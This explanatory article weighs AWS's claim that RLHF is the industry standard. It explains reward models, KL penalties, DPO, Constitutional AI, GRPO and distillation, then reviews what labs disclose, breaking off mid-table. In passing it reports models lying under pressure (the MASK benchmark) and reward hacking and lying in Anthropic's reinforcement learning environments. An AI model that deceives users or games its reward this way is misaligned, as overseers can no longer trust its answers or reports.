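# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the industry standard for language models: the claims and the evidence

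## What is claimed for RLHF, and what is it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers that a model has written, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to write answers that the second one scores highly. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls RLHF "the industry standard technique" for ensuring that large language models produce "truthful, harmless, and helpful" content in *What is RLHF?*, a page for customers. AWS also says that RLHF "makes the ML [machine learning] model more accurate" and, in a heading, that it "Enhances user satisfaction".

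AWS cites no study for these claims and does not say who recognizes RLHF as the industry standard. Its page ends by recommending Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth, an AWS service for collecting human judgments of model output. The service stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. AWS's commercial interest does not make its claims false, and other companies make similar ones. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* lists better "relevance, accuracy and ethics" among the method's main uses in language models.

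AWS's examples fit its claims poorly. To illustrate accuracy, it describes a machine translation that is already "technically correct" but sounds unnatural. Further training makes the translation sound more natural, which improves its style, not its accuracy. To illustrate satisfaction, AWS compares a terse weather report with a chatty one and assumes that users will like the chatty one.

*Improving your LLMs with RLHF on Amazon SageMaker*, an AWS tutorial that repeats the industry-standard sentence almost word for word, reports a small test. Engineers trained GPT-J-6B, an open model, first on example answers and then with RLHF, and asked annotators to compare the two versions on 100 prompts. The annotators preferred the RLHF version 30 times and the earlier version 16 times, with 54 ties. If they had no real preference, a split at least that uneven among the 46 decided cases would occur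 by chance five or six times in a hundred. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.134 to 0.129. The engineers also describe the RLHF answers as tending to be more "factually correct", but one of the few samples they print wrongly calls the English sea captain Martin Frobisher Spanish, and another lists bologna among the things an angler might catch. The test is weak evidence that people prefer the RLHF answers and almost no evidence that those answers are more accurate.

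AWS's wording combines claims that need different evidence. Developers' reports about their training are the evidence for whether RLHF is the industry standard, but a standard method could still work badly. Testing whether RLHF makes models more accurate requires asking the same model questions with known answers before and after RLHF, with the rest of the training held fixed. The best evidence of user satisfaction is what people who use a product for their own purposes report, and whether they come back. An annotator who picks the better of two answers to somebody else's question supplies only indirect evidence of that satisfaction. "Ensuring" is a stronger claim still, since a method can make falsehoods and harm rarer without ruling them out.

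### Origins

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, so somebody has to specify what earns the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviour for which nobody could easily write such a rule, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the choices and used it to train the program. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. OpenAI researchers applied the idea to text in 2019 and used it in 2020 to train models that write summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the template for chatbots with InstructGPT,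 which they built at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3. Lambert (2026) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when OpenAI announced ChatGPT in late 2022, it described the training as RLHF by the same methods as InstructGPT, with slightly different data collection.

### How the training works

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of writing only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues a text whether or not the continuation answers a question. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base with RLHF and other methods, names Bush, gives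 the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models named the right president, but the later training changed the form of the answer. Much of what people notice about RLHF is this kind of change in form.

All training after the base model is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to imitate them, using the same next-piece prediction as before. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Imitation is limited because an example shows one acceptable answer, but not which of two answers is better or what to avoid. People can also often recognize a good answer they could not have written.

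Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking implies a winner for every pair, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. About 57% of these were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for question answering and classification, so most of the judgments concerned text with no single correct answer. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these were the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than any broader "human values".

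The comparisons go to train the reward model. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To get from choices to numbers, RLHF borrows an assumption from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

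$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 1.0. With a gap of 1.0, the formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer $1/(1+e^{-1})$ of the time, or about 73%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%. Because only differences count, a reward has no meaning on its own. A high reward means that people would pick the answer over the alternatives, which may all be poor.

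Developers fit the reward model by minimizing a loss, a number that is small when the prediction matches what the person chose. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the person chose the answer that scored 2.0, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If they chose the other answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and training pushes harder to narrow or reverse the gap between the scores. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to predict the labelers' choices as well as the model can. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Because the labelers often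 disagreed among themselves, the models could not have done much better.

The formula has no term for truth. The reward model can learn to penalize false statements when labelers notice them and mark the answers down, but if labelers miss one, training raises the score of whatever made the false answer attractive. Any effect of RLHF on accuracy therefore depends on what the labelers knew or took the time to check.

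In the last stage, the language model writes answers to a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores them without human involvement. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. Because the reward model gives one score to the whole answer, a clear, well-organized reply with one wrong sentence can still outscore other replies.

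Without a brake, this stage tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labelers, and it is most reliable on the sort of text that they compared. Train against it hard enough, and the language model drifts towards text that scores well while its real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who devised this measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The training then looks for the model $\pi$ that achieves

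$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y) \,\big], \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the answers that $\pi$ writes to them, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The log-ratio $d(x,y)$ compares how likely the two models are to write the answer. Averaged over the answers of the model in training, it is the KL divergence.

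With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, an answer with a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5 has a penalty of 0.5, so it counts for 1.5. A log-ratio of 5 means that the model in training is about 148 times as likely to write this answer as the starting model was. An answer with a reward of only 1.6 would count for more if both models were equally likely to write it, because it would have no penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the starting model, and a smaller one lets it change more to increase the reward. For the final version of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in training on ordinary text, because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some reading comprehension and translation tests. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model.

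### Where the AWS account departs from this

AWS describes the last stage differently. It says the language model "internally evaluates a series of responses" before it replies, then chooses the one likely to bring the greatest reward. This resembles best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. That technique leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires extra computation for every question. RLHF changes the weights during training, after which the language model writes a single answer without using the reward model.

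Best-of-N can only select among answers the model would have written, whereas RLHF changes what the model tends to write on every prompt, including kinds of prompt that no labeler saw. Its side effects can therefore spread as widely as its benefits. AWS's SageMaker tutorial correctly explains that the model must maximize the estimated reward "without drifting too far from the original model".

The explainer makes another mistake that bears directly on the accuracy claim. Its running example is a chatbot that answers questions about a company's internal documents, and AWS suggests fine-tuning it by "techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation". Retrieval-augmented generation looks up relevant documents when a question arrives and places them in the prompt. It is not a form of fine-tuning, and it would probably make such a chatbot more accurate even without human feedback. Anyone who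 built the system as AWS describes it and got better answers could not credit RLHF without further testing.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

AWS's three adjectives resemble those in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that calls an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. In this account, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task as concisely as it can, asks for details it needs, and redirects a request that rests on a misunderstanding. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice. Honesty, which is broader here than in everyday use, includes giving accurate information, being right 80% of the time when claiming 80% confidence, and not misrepresenting one's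 own abilities.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were goals set out in a paper that mostly studied prompting and preference models and did not report a model trained by RLHF. Askell and colleagues chose the words because they are "simple and memorable", admitted that all three are at least somewhat subjective, and expected them to conflict. For example, an assistant cannot help someone build a bomb and remain harmless to everyone else, and honest feedback can hurt the person who asked for it. Whoever deploys a system has to decide whose interests count and which criterion takes priority, and they cannot settle this beforehand by collecting more comparison data.

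AWS's version replaces "honest" with "truthful". *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. A model that learned a wrong date from its training text and repeats it is honest but not truthful. One that holds the right date internally but gives a different one to please the user is neither. Honesty guarantees truthfulness if everything a system believes is true, but no current model meets that condition.

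Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty because measuring honesty means comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and they saw no way to read beliefs out of a "big black box". They counted invented details in tasks such as summarization and used a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They conceded that this captured only a small part of what truthfulness means. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores accuracy and honesty separately. It found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models that did well on truthfulness tests often lied under pressure. A rise in truthfulness scores is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more honest.

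How labelers apply the criteria matters as much as the definitions. During training, the InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness to the user first when the criteria conflicted. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was "what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from a different ordering of priorities than the one used to evaluate the finished system. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same three criteria to define an aligned assistant. It reported some improvement in honesty and called its work on that problem "just scratching the surface". The Anthropic team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström,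 Methnani and colleagues (2024) criticize this choice as likely to produce inconsistent standards.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also doubt that RLHF can do much for truthfulness in principle. They argue that reward models are meant to save human effort, and that less human effort means fewer chances to catch factual errors. This objection is stronger for errors that take work to find. It is weaker for a general habit such as inventing details that are not in the source text, because labelers can spot the habit in a few examples and a reward model might then penalize it everywhere. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

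### A narrow and a broad sense

People use "RLHF" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it is the procedure above, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model against that reward model. In the broad sense, it is any training on judgments of which answer is better, no matter who judges or which algorithm is used. "Preference tuning" is a clearer name for the broad sense. Lambert treats RLHF as one kind of preference tuning, but notes that people loosely use the term for several overlapping approaches.

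The broad sense of RLHF includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers. It excludes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward is based on an automatic check, such as whether an answer passes a test or gives the correct number, instead of on preferences.

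Whether RLHF is the industry standard depends largely on which sense of the term is meant. Suppose a lab has a language model compare answers and then applies DPO to the results. The lab uses RLHF in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, because its method involves no human feedback, reward model or reinforcement learning. A survey of such labs could find that all of them use RLHF or that none do, depending on the definition.

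AWS calls a separate reward model based on human feedback the "core of RLHF", so its claim of dominance is almost certainly about the narrow procedure. Evidence that labs do some kind of preference tuning would not be enough to support that claim. AWS's more recent product news suggests a wider range of techniques. In June 2026, *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) announced new training options for customers and named supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards and AI feedback as existing techniques. These were examples, not a full list, but they did not include human feedback.

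## Which other methods now do part of the same job?

Researchers have found substitutes for each part of RLHF: the human judge, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Some newer methods replace only one part, while others keep only the reinforcement learning. Developers often use several of these methods one after another on the same model.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO keeps the comparisons but needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as RLHF, the highest reward after the KL penalty. That objective has an exact solution. For a reward $r$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, the best possible model is

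$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e$, about 2.7. $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to one, but it is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.

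Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the model. Let $d(x,y)$ again be the log-ratio from the KL penalty, which compares how likely a model and its starting point are to write answer $y$. For the best possible model,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,d(x,y) + \log Z(x)\,\big].$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels out. Putting the remaining term into the loss that normally fits a reward model gives the DPO loss for one comparison,

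$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x,y_c) - d(x,y_r)\,]\big),$$

where $d$ is now the log-ratio of the model in training, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are again the chosen and rejected answers. The language model's own log-ratios have taken the place of the reward model's scores, so fitting the comparisons and training the language model become one step.

When training starts, the model has not yet changed, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

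DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but they can produce different models. RLHF scores new answers that the model generates during training, whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. The DPO loss also depends only on how much the probability of the chosen answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. If training halved the first probability and cut the second to an eighth, the loss would be the same as if it had doubled the first and halved the second. Lambert reports that both probabilities often do fall, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data. He interprets several comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, though the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

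DPO can train a model to be more helpful, truthful or harmless, depending on which answers the comparisons favor. Like RLHF, it rewards false answers if the judge prefers them. The comparisons don't have to come from human judges. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a version about a fiftieth of the size, assuming that the larger model would usually write the better answer.

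### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling keeps the human judges and the reward model but replaces the reinforcement learning with imitation. The language model writes many answers to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30 or more, and the reward model scores them. Developers then fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring answers, as they would on answers written by people. The selection works as in best-of-N sampling but happens during training, so the model needs to write only one answer to a user's question.

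Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt selects answers with rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall drops the fifth prompt and takes two answers to the third, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7.

Selecting across prompts in this way is risky because only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. An answer to one prompt can score higher than an answer to another without being better.

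Rejection sampling uses a reward model to filter answers and trains the language model on those that score well, even if they are false. The language model never trains on the rejected answers, so it gets no direct signal about what to avoid. Developers can replace the reward model with an answer key to improve accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Judgments by a language model

AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model, mainly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one by a leading language model costs less than a cent. He describes human judgments as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments as consistent but biased. For example, language models tend to prefer their own writing. More data averages out noise, but it does not remove a bias shared by all the judgments.

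In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used AI feedback for harmlessness and kept human judges for helpfulness. They started with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, with no training in harmlessness. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, of which crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest.

In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers prompted the model to criticize its answer and then rewrite it. The new version advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers had the model revise its answer to each prompt four times, using one of 16 written principles drawn at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions along with ordinary helpful answers.

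The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them according to a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. In the basic version, the researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each answer, so a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one. They combined the resulting 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and applied reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

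People therefore still supplied the principles and about 43% of the comparisons. Developers who wanted a different standard of harmlessness could rewrite a principle instead of paying for new labels. Over-optimization was still a problem. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

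AI feedback suits helpfulness and harmlessness when the judge model can assess them from the text. To assess truthfulness, the judge needs accurate information or a way to look it up. If it has learned the same misconceptions as the model being trained, it will approve false statements based on them.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking answers, often written for one prompt. A language model acts as the judge, marking each answer against the rubric, and reinforcement learning uses the mark as its reward. The rubric and the judge replace the human comparisons and the reward model fitted to them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using this method for helpfulness and safety, with reference answers to guide the judge.

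Lambert reprints instructions for writing rubrics on science questions. They call for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for points an answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. A rubric on mechanical energy might give 5 marks for stating that the total stays constant, 3 for working out the figures and 1 for a concrete example such as a pendulum. If the marks are added, an answer that states the principle and mentions a pendulum but leaves out the figures gets 6 out of 9. A single comparison would show only whether this answer was better or worse than another.

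Rubrics can cover tone, clarity and relevance, which simple programs can't check, but mistakes by the rubric's author and by the judge both affect the reward. In another of Lambert's examples, the request is for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five, from different cultures and periods, with the significance and mysterious origins of each. One criterion covers both accurate information and good organization, but none specifically requires that the artifacts exist. A model could invent all five and score well unless the judge recognized that they were invented or looked them up.

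A rubric can serve any of the three aims, given a good reference answer and a competent judge. Language models often both write and apply the rubric, and using the same model for both could repeat a mistake at both steps.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A program can check some answers automatically, for example by comparing the last line of a calculation with the known result or by running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns these checks into rewards, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It keeps the reinforcement learning but removes the human comparisons and the reward model.

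Developers often pair these rewards with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), though it also works with a reward model. Any such algorithm needs to know whether an answer did better than expected. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional copy of the model to predict the reward. GRPO avoids the extra copy by having the language model write a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average. For answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$, the advantage is

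$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model answers an arithmetic problem four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5 = 1$ and each wrong answer has $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about 1.73, and each wrong answer would have about −0.58. If all four were right, or all four wrong, the model would have no difference in rewards to learn from.

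Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, so some researchers leave the division out. Lambert points out that this has a drawback, because the model may learn the most from a hard problem that it rarely solves.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. So when faulty reasoning leads to a correct result, training reinforces that reasoning. If the check gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", a guess can raise the reward but never lower it. Verifiable rewards can therefore train a model to be accurate without training it to admit uncertainty.

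These rewards directly promote truthfulness only where a program can recognize a correct answer. They help users who want working code or correct sums, but checking the result does not show whether the explanation was rude or the code had a harmful purpose. The distinction between a program that checks answers and a model that judges them is also less clear than the term "verifiable" suggests. For its verifiable tasks, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes using both programs and a language model that compares answers with known solutions.

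### Written policies and character traits

Constitutional AI gives written principles to a critic or judge, while deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, teaches a written policy to the model that answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced it in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), and Lambert reports that OpenAI used it for o1 and other reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

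A reasoning model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy, and a judge model selects the answers that apply it well. Developers then fine-tune the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the rules. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the policy supplies the reward. The policy and the judge replace human comparisons of answers.

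The method is mainly meant to make the model harmless, which includes telling dangerous requests from innocent ones that resemble them. It can also help keep the model helpful if the policy is clear about what the model should answer. A safety policy contains few of the facts that users ask about, so there is little reason to expect this training alone to improve general accuracy.

Character training changes how curious, warm, blunt or playful a model's answers are. Lambert quotes an interview in which Amanda Askell of Anthropic describes the company's version as a variant of Constitutional AI "without any human data". Researchers write down traits. The model then generates questions related to them, answers the questions and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic's researchers still check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

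Lambert illustrates the result of character training with versions of Llama 3.1 8B that respond to "Where can I buy steroids?" The original model's reply is only that it can't help. A sarcastic version jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a caring one suggests healthier approaches. All of them refuse, but in different tones. A better tone may make a model more pleasant to use, and so more helpful, but it doesn't make the model more truthful. Lambert warns that the same techniques can give a model bad traits as easily as good ones, and he says that as of 2026 nobody has publicly established how much character training increases users' preference for a model.

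### Combining specialist models

Training one model for many purposes can improve one skill while weakening another. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* calls this a "see-saw" effect. Developers can pool all the tasks in one run, train on them in sequence, or merge the weights of separately trained models. A newer option is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which developers train a specialist model for each area and then use the specialists to teach one final model.

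"Distillation" means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student writes the answers used in training. The teacher reads each answer and gives the probability that it would have chosen each token at that point. For token $y_t$, the signal is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

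where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If a mathematics teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. With 0.1 from the teacher and 0.4 from the student, it is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. An answer of a thousand tokens yields a thousand such signals, whereas a reward model usually gives one score to the whole.

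Fine-tuning the student on stored answers from the teacher would be simpler, but *Open-MOPD* (2026) notes that these answers may not match what the student writes. A student trained only on its teacher's text has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes. MOPD corrects the student's own text at the points where it goes wrong.

The student can come close to its teachers, but not on every test. Xiaomi's model scored 89.3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before distillation and 94.1 after it, slightly above its best teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it rose from 42.5 to 45.4, still below its best teacher's 51.7. On a creative writing test it fell from 90.1 to 86.2. In an experiment with six specialists that handled images as well as text, the procedure in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared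 with 79.8% for the strongest earlier method.

In the final stage, the teachers' probabilities replace the human judge and the reward model. For *Motif 3* (2026), developers trained six of seven specialists with GRPO, then switched off the automatic checks during distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve specialists, including one each for mathematics, human preference, safety and abstention. With suitable teachers, the method can therefore serve all three aims, but the student may also learn the teachers' faults.

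Solar Open 2 sends each prompt to exactly one of its twelve teachers. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), most versions of the method choose the teacher by a label for the prompt's subject. A question about a dangerous drug dose needs both medical accuracy and caution, so sending it to one specialist teacher may lose the benefit of another. Lambert's more general formula allows a weighted mixture of teachers for each prompt.

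### Which methods count as RLHF?

In the grid below, "learned reward" means a separate reward model trained on comparisons, not a general language model that grades answers against a rubric or policy. The entries describe the usual form of each method.

| Method | Human comparisons? | Learned reward? | Reinforcement learning? | Automatic check? | RLHF in which sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Narrow and broad |
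| DPO | Yes, or AI comparisons | No | No | No | Broad |
| Rejection sampling with a reward model | Yes, or AI comparisons | Yes | No | No | Broad |
| Constitutional AI | For helpfulness only | Yes | Yes | No | Broad; narrow for helpfulness |
| Rubric rewards | No | No | Yes | No | Broad |
| Verifiable rewards with GRPO | No | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Deliberative alignment | No | No | Yes | No | Broad |
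| Character training, Anthropic's version | No | Yes | Yes | No | Broad |
| MOPD, final stage | No | No | Yes, with the teacher's signal as reward | No | Neither |

Rubric rewards and deliberative alignment are borderline cases of preference tuning. The judge may score answers one at a time without comparing them, but training still favours the answers it scores higher. They count as preference tuning for that reason, though a definition that required explicit comparisons would exclude them. Sources also differ on how to classify rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the "most basic RLHF technique" although it involves no reinforcement learning.

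When MOPD is the final stage of a model's training, that stage alone does not show whether the training included RLHF. A developer could train a human-preference teacher by RLHF in the narrow sense and a mathematics teacher with verifiable rewards, then distil both into a student that is never itself trained on human comparisons or with a reward model.

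## Do the leading labs in fact use RLHF?

Some leading labs use RLHF, but the labs with the strongest models publish too little for anyone to say how many. Anthropic says it pays people to choose between answers. OpenAI says it trains its models by reinforcement learning, but does not say what it rewards them for. Developers that release their models' weights describe their training more fully, and RLHF plays a smaller part in their recent recipes than it did in InstructGPT.

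### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety report released with that model in September, covers data and training in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The passage does not identify the source of the reward, which could be a reward model trained on human comparisons, an automatic check, a language model applying a written policy, or a mixture of these. OpenAI also credits the model's better behaviour partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", which does not specify who or what does the grading.

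OpenAI's description of its training data has changed over the past year. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI said the data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The matching passage for GPT-6 Astra does not mention human trainers, but another document shows that people still make some of that model's training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that the EU's AI Act requires, OpenAI says that it and its vendors create training data. It gives the example of experienced professionals who helped it produce data on "real-world knowledge work".

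The form does not show whether people compared answers. The professionals might have produced example answers, tasks for reinforcement learning or comparisons. OpenAI also says that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but does not say whether it uses any ratings they give. The form covers where the data came from, under headings such as public datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but not how the developer used it in training, so OpenAI could complete every field without mentioning RLHF.

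Anthropic discloses more about human comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, has a short section on the crowd workers Anthropic hires through outside platforms to "help improve our models through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means choosing the best of two or more answers, which is the human part of RLHF.

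Anthropic does not say here that it trained Fable 5.1 by RLHF in the narrow sense. The section is about Anthropic's models in general, and in it the company does not explain whether it uses the workers' choices to train a reward model, uses them directly in a method such as DPO, or uses them to test trained models. Anthropic's summary has one sentence on the training method, about "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. The training certainly involved reinforcement learning, because another part of the card covers lying and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) in the model's reinforcement learning environments.

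Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the new system card, found "no meaningful differences" between the card's training summary and earlier ones. Anthropic may have kept the same training method, but the summary is general enough that it would also fit a different one.

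### What the more open developers report

Much more is public about models whose developers release the weights. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast with written notes from June 2026, compares their recipes. Timbers and the host, Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, had both worked on Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), so they know that model's training at first hand. For the other models, they rely on the developers' technical reports. Lambert says he made the slides behind the notes with AI assistance.

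The table combines their review with the OpenAI and Anthropic documents and Xiaomi's technical report on MiMo-V2-Flash. "Not specified" means that the account of training omits the matter, though the lab may still use the method. OpenAI's row describes GPT-6 Astra, not the newer models in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed in November. The table does not cover Google, Meta, xAI or Alibaba.

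| Lab and model | Date | Human comparisons | AI feedback | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Yes, for its models in general | Not specified | Not specified; reinforcement learning environments |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; reinforcement learning for three specialists, then for the combined model |
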